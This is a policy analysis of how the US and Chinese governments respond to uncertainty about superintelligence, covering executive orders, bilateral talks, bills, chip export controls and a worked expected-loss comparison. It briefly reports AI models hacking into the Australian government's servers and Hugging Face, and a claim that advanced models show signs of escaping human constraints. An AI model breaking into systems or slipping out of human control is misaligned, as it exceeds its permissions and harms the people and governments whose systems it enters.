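President Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" reveals less than it appears to. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order he signed on 29 September replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's term. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, notes that the order binds only federal agencies. An American government document about superintelligence might now concern a chatbot that fills in forms. Chinese analysts who search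 such documents for signs that Washington expects a decisive advantage could easily be misled, so the new name may add to the ambiguity between the two governments.

Trump may still accept some regulation. On 8 October he said the White House was considering how to regulate developers of advanced AI, according to The News International's *Trump draws a crucial line between ‘artificial intelligence’ and ‘super intelligence’* (2026). This does not contradict his speech at the United Nations, because a president can oppose international control and still want national rules.

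Trump and President Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. This channel resembles the one that the players in *Robot Insurgency* wanted, and little would be lost by having it even if AGI turns out to be far away. Researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing recommend small practical steps of this kind, citing the hotlines and confidence-building measures of the Cold War, and think calls for sweeping agreements may be unrealistic. Such talks suit leaders who cannot agree on how likely AGI is, since neither has to accept the other's estimate before setting up a hotline.

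Xi's state visit to Washington in September offered another opportunity for agreement. On the second day, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) uses the incident to argue that the two countries need guard rails to prevent a war that neither wants.

### Evaluations and legislation

Testing models takes more resources than making statements but commits a government to very little. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind leading American models in performance and security. Such tests let a government gather information before acting and reduce one kind of ambiguity about a rival. However, they cover only models that outsiders can obtain, and a secret programme would not release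 its best model. The US government also had a commercial reason to publicise a foreign competitor's shortcomings.

Legislation would be harder to undo. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in the US Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

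- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

These bills deal mainly with dangerous models at home, not with a rival's success. Schiff's approval requirement comes closest to a rule of waiting under ambiguity, because it would keep a model off the market until the government had examined it. But waiting is not always safe here either, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, longer than some forecasters expect AI to take to replace the best human AI researchers. A legislator who thinks the technology is probably dangerous, or who is responding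 to public alarm, could support any of the three bills without being averse to ambiguity.

China's economic planning agency also intends to speed up AI laws and set safety standards that cover the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). In the same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

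The Qiushi essay is closer to worst-case reasoning than anything Trump said in September, because it gives an extreme possibility as a reason for concern. It is also evidence that not all influential people in China doubt superintelligence. But an essay in a party journal is not a decision by Xi, and calling an outcome possible does not show whether the writer thinks its probability is small, large or unknown. China's leaders also have other reasons to regulate AI, including controlling information and influencing international rules.

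### Export controls, sabotage and force

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the most costly measure that either government has openly taken against the other's AI development. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as trying to slow Chinese companies' work on advanced models. When the Biden administration introduced the restrictions in October 2022, it justified them mainly by citing military uses such as weapons design. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. A large lead is useful whatever AI turns out to do, so the policy can appeal equally to someone who is unsure about AGI and to someone who has never thought about it and just wants to stay ahead of China.

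The Trump administration has treated the restrictions as negotiable. In April 2025 it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it agreed to grant licences. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. A president acting on the worst case of a Chinese AGI would be unlikely to allow sales of better chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Trump may have doubted that the chips would give China a decisive advantage, valued the revenue, or hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Chips already sold are hard to recover, even if the government later withdraws the licence. Tightening the rules may also be hard to reverse, because it encourages China to develop its own chips.

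Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have sabotaged or bombed the other's AGI projects. The absence of open attacks is weak evidence that ambiguity restrains them, since nuclear deterrence, trade and disbelief in AGI could each explain it. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI.

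Sabotage might also have happened without outsiders noticing. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. If sabotage of AI development looks like an ordinary software fault, even the victim might not recognise it.

| Measure | How easily reversed | Main danger addressed | Role of ambiguity | Other explanations |
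|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's statements | Very easily | International limits on American AI | None stated; he dismissed warnings of catastrophe | Commercial interest, rivalry |
| US–China talks | Easily | Crises and accidents | Talks could reduce it | Ordinary diplomacy |
| Tests of Chinese models | Easily | Security flaws and a rival's progress | Tests reduce part of it | Promotion of American products |
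| Three US bills | By a new law | Dangerous models at home | Evaluation comes before a decision to block | Public alarm, a belief that the danger is likely |
| China's planned laws and standards | By new rules | Unsafe AI systems | The Qiushi essay points to a possible catastrophe | Political control, international influence |
| US chip controls | Permits easily, effects slowly | China's military and technological strength | Not the main stated reason | Rivalry, bargaining, revenue |
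| Sabotage or force | Hardly at all | A rival's AGI | No known case | Not applicable |

### Fear of a rival and fear of losing control

The measures in the table respond to two dangers, a rival's success and the loss of control of AI. Chip controls are meant to slow a rival down, while rules on dangerous models would slow a country's own companies. A leader who fears only a rival's success will want chip controls and may oppose rules on models. In *Two Moonshots*, for example, the players who worried most about China wanted to help American companies go faster. A leader who fears losing control of AI may want both countries to slow down together.

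Ambiguity can favour either speeding up AI development or agreeing to slow down. Suppose that a rival's decisive advantage and a loss of control over AI would each bring a loss of 100. If the government speeds up its own programme, the rival has a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, but the chance of losing control could be anywhere from 5 to 40%. If the two countries agree to slow down, the chance of losing control is 5%, but the rival might cheat, so its chance of gaining the advantage could be anywhere from 10 to 35%. The expected loss is between 15 and 50 from speeding up and between 15 and 40 from an agreement, so a leader who follows the worst-case rule prefers the agreement. If safety research then lowered the highest estimate of losing control from 40 to 20% for the faster programme, its worst-case loss would fall to 30, below the agreement's 40, and the same leader would choose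 to speed up.

A preventive attack on a rival's project might reduce both dangers if that project was their main source. But it would also end the cooperation that the players in *Robot Insurgency* thought they would need against AI agents that nobody controlled. Nor would it address the danger from laboratories in the attacker's own country. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian government's servers belonged to an American company, so bombing data centres in China would not have stopped them.
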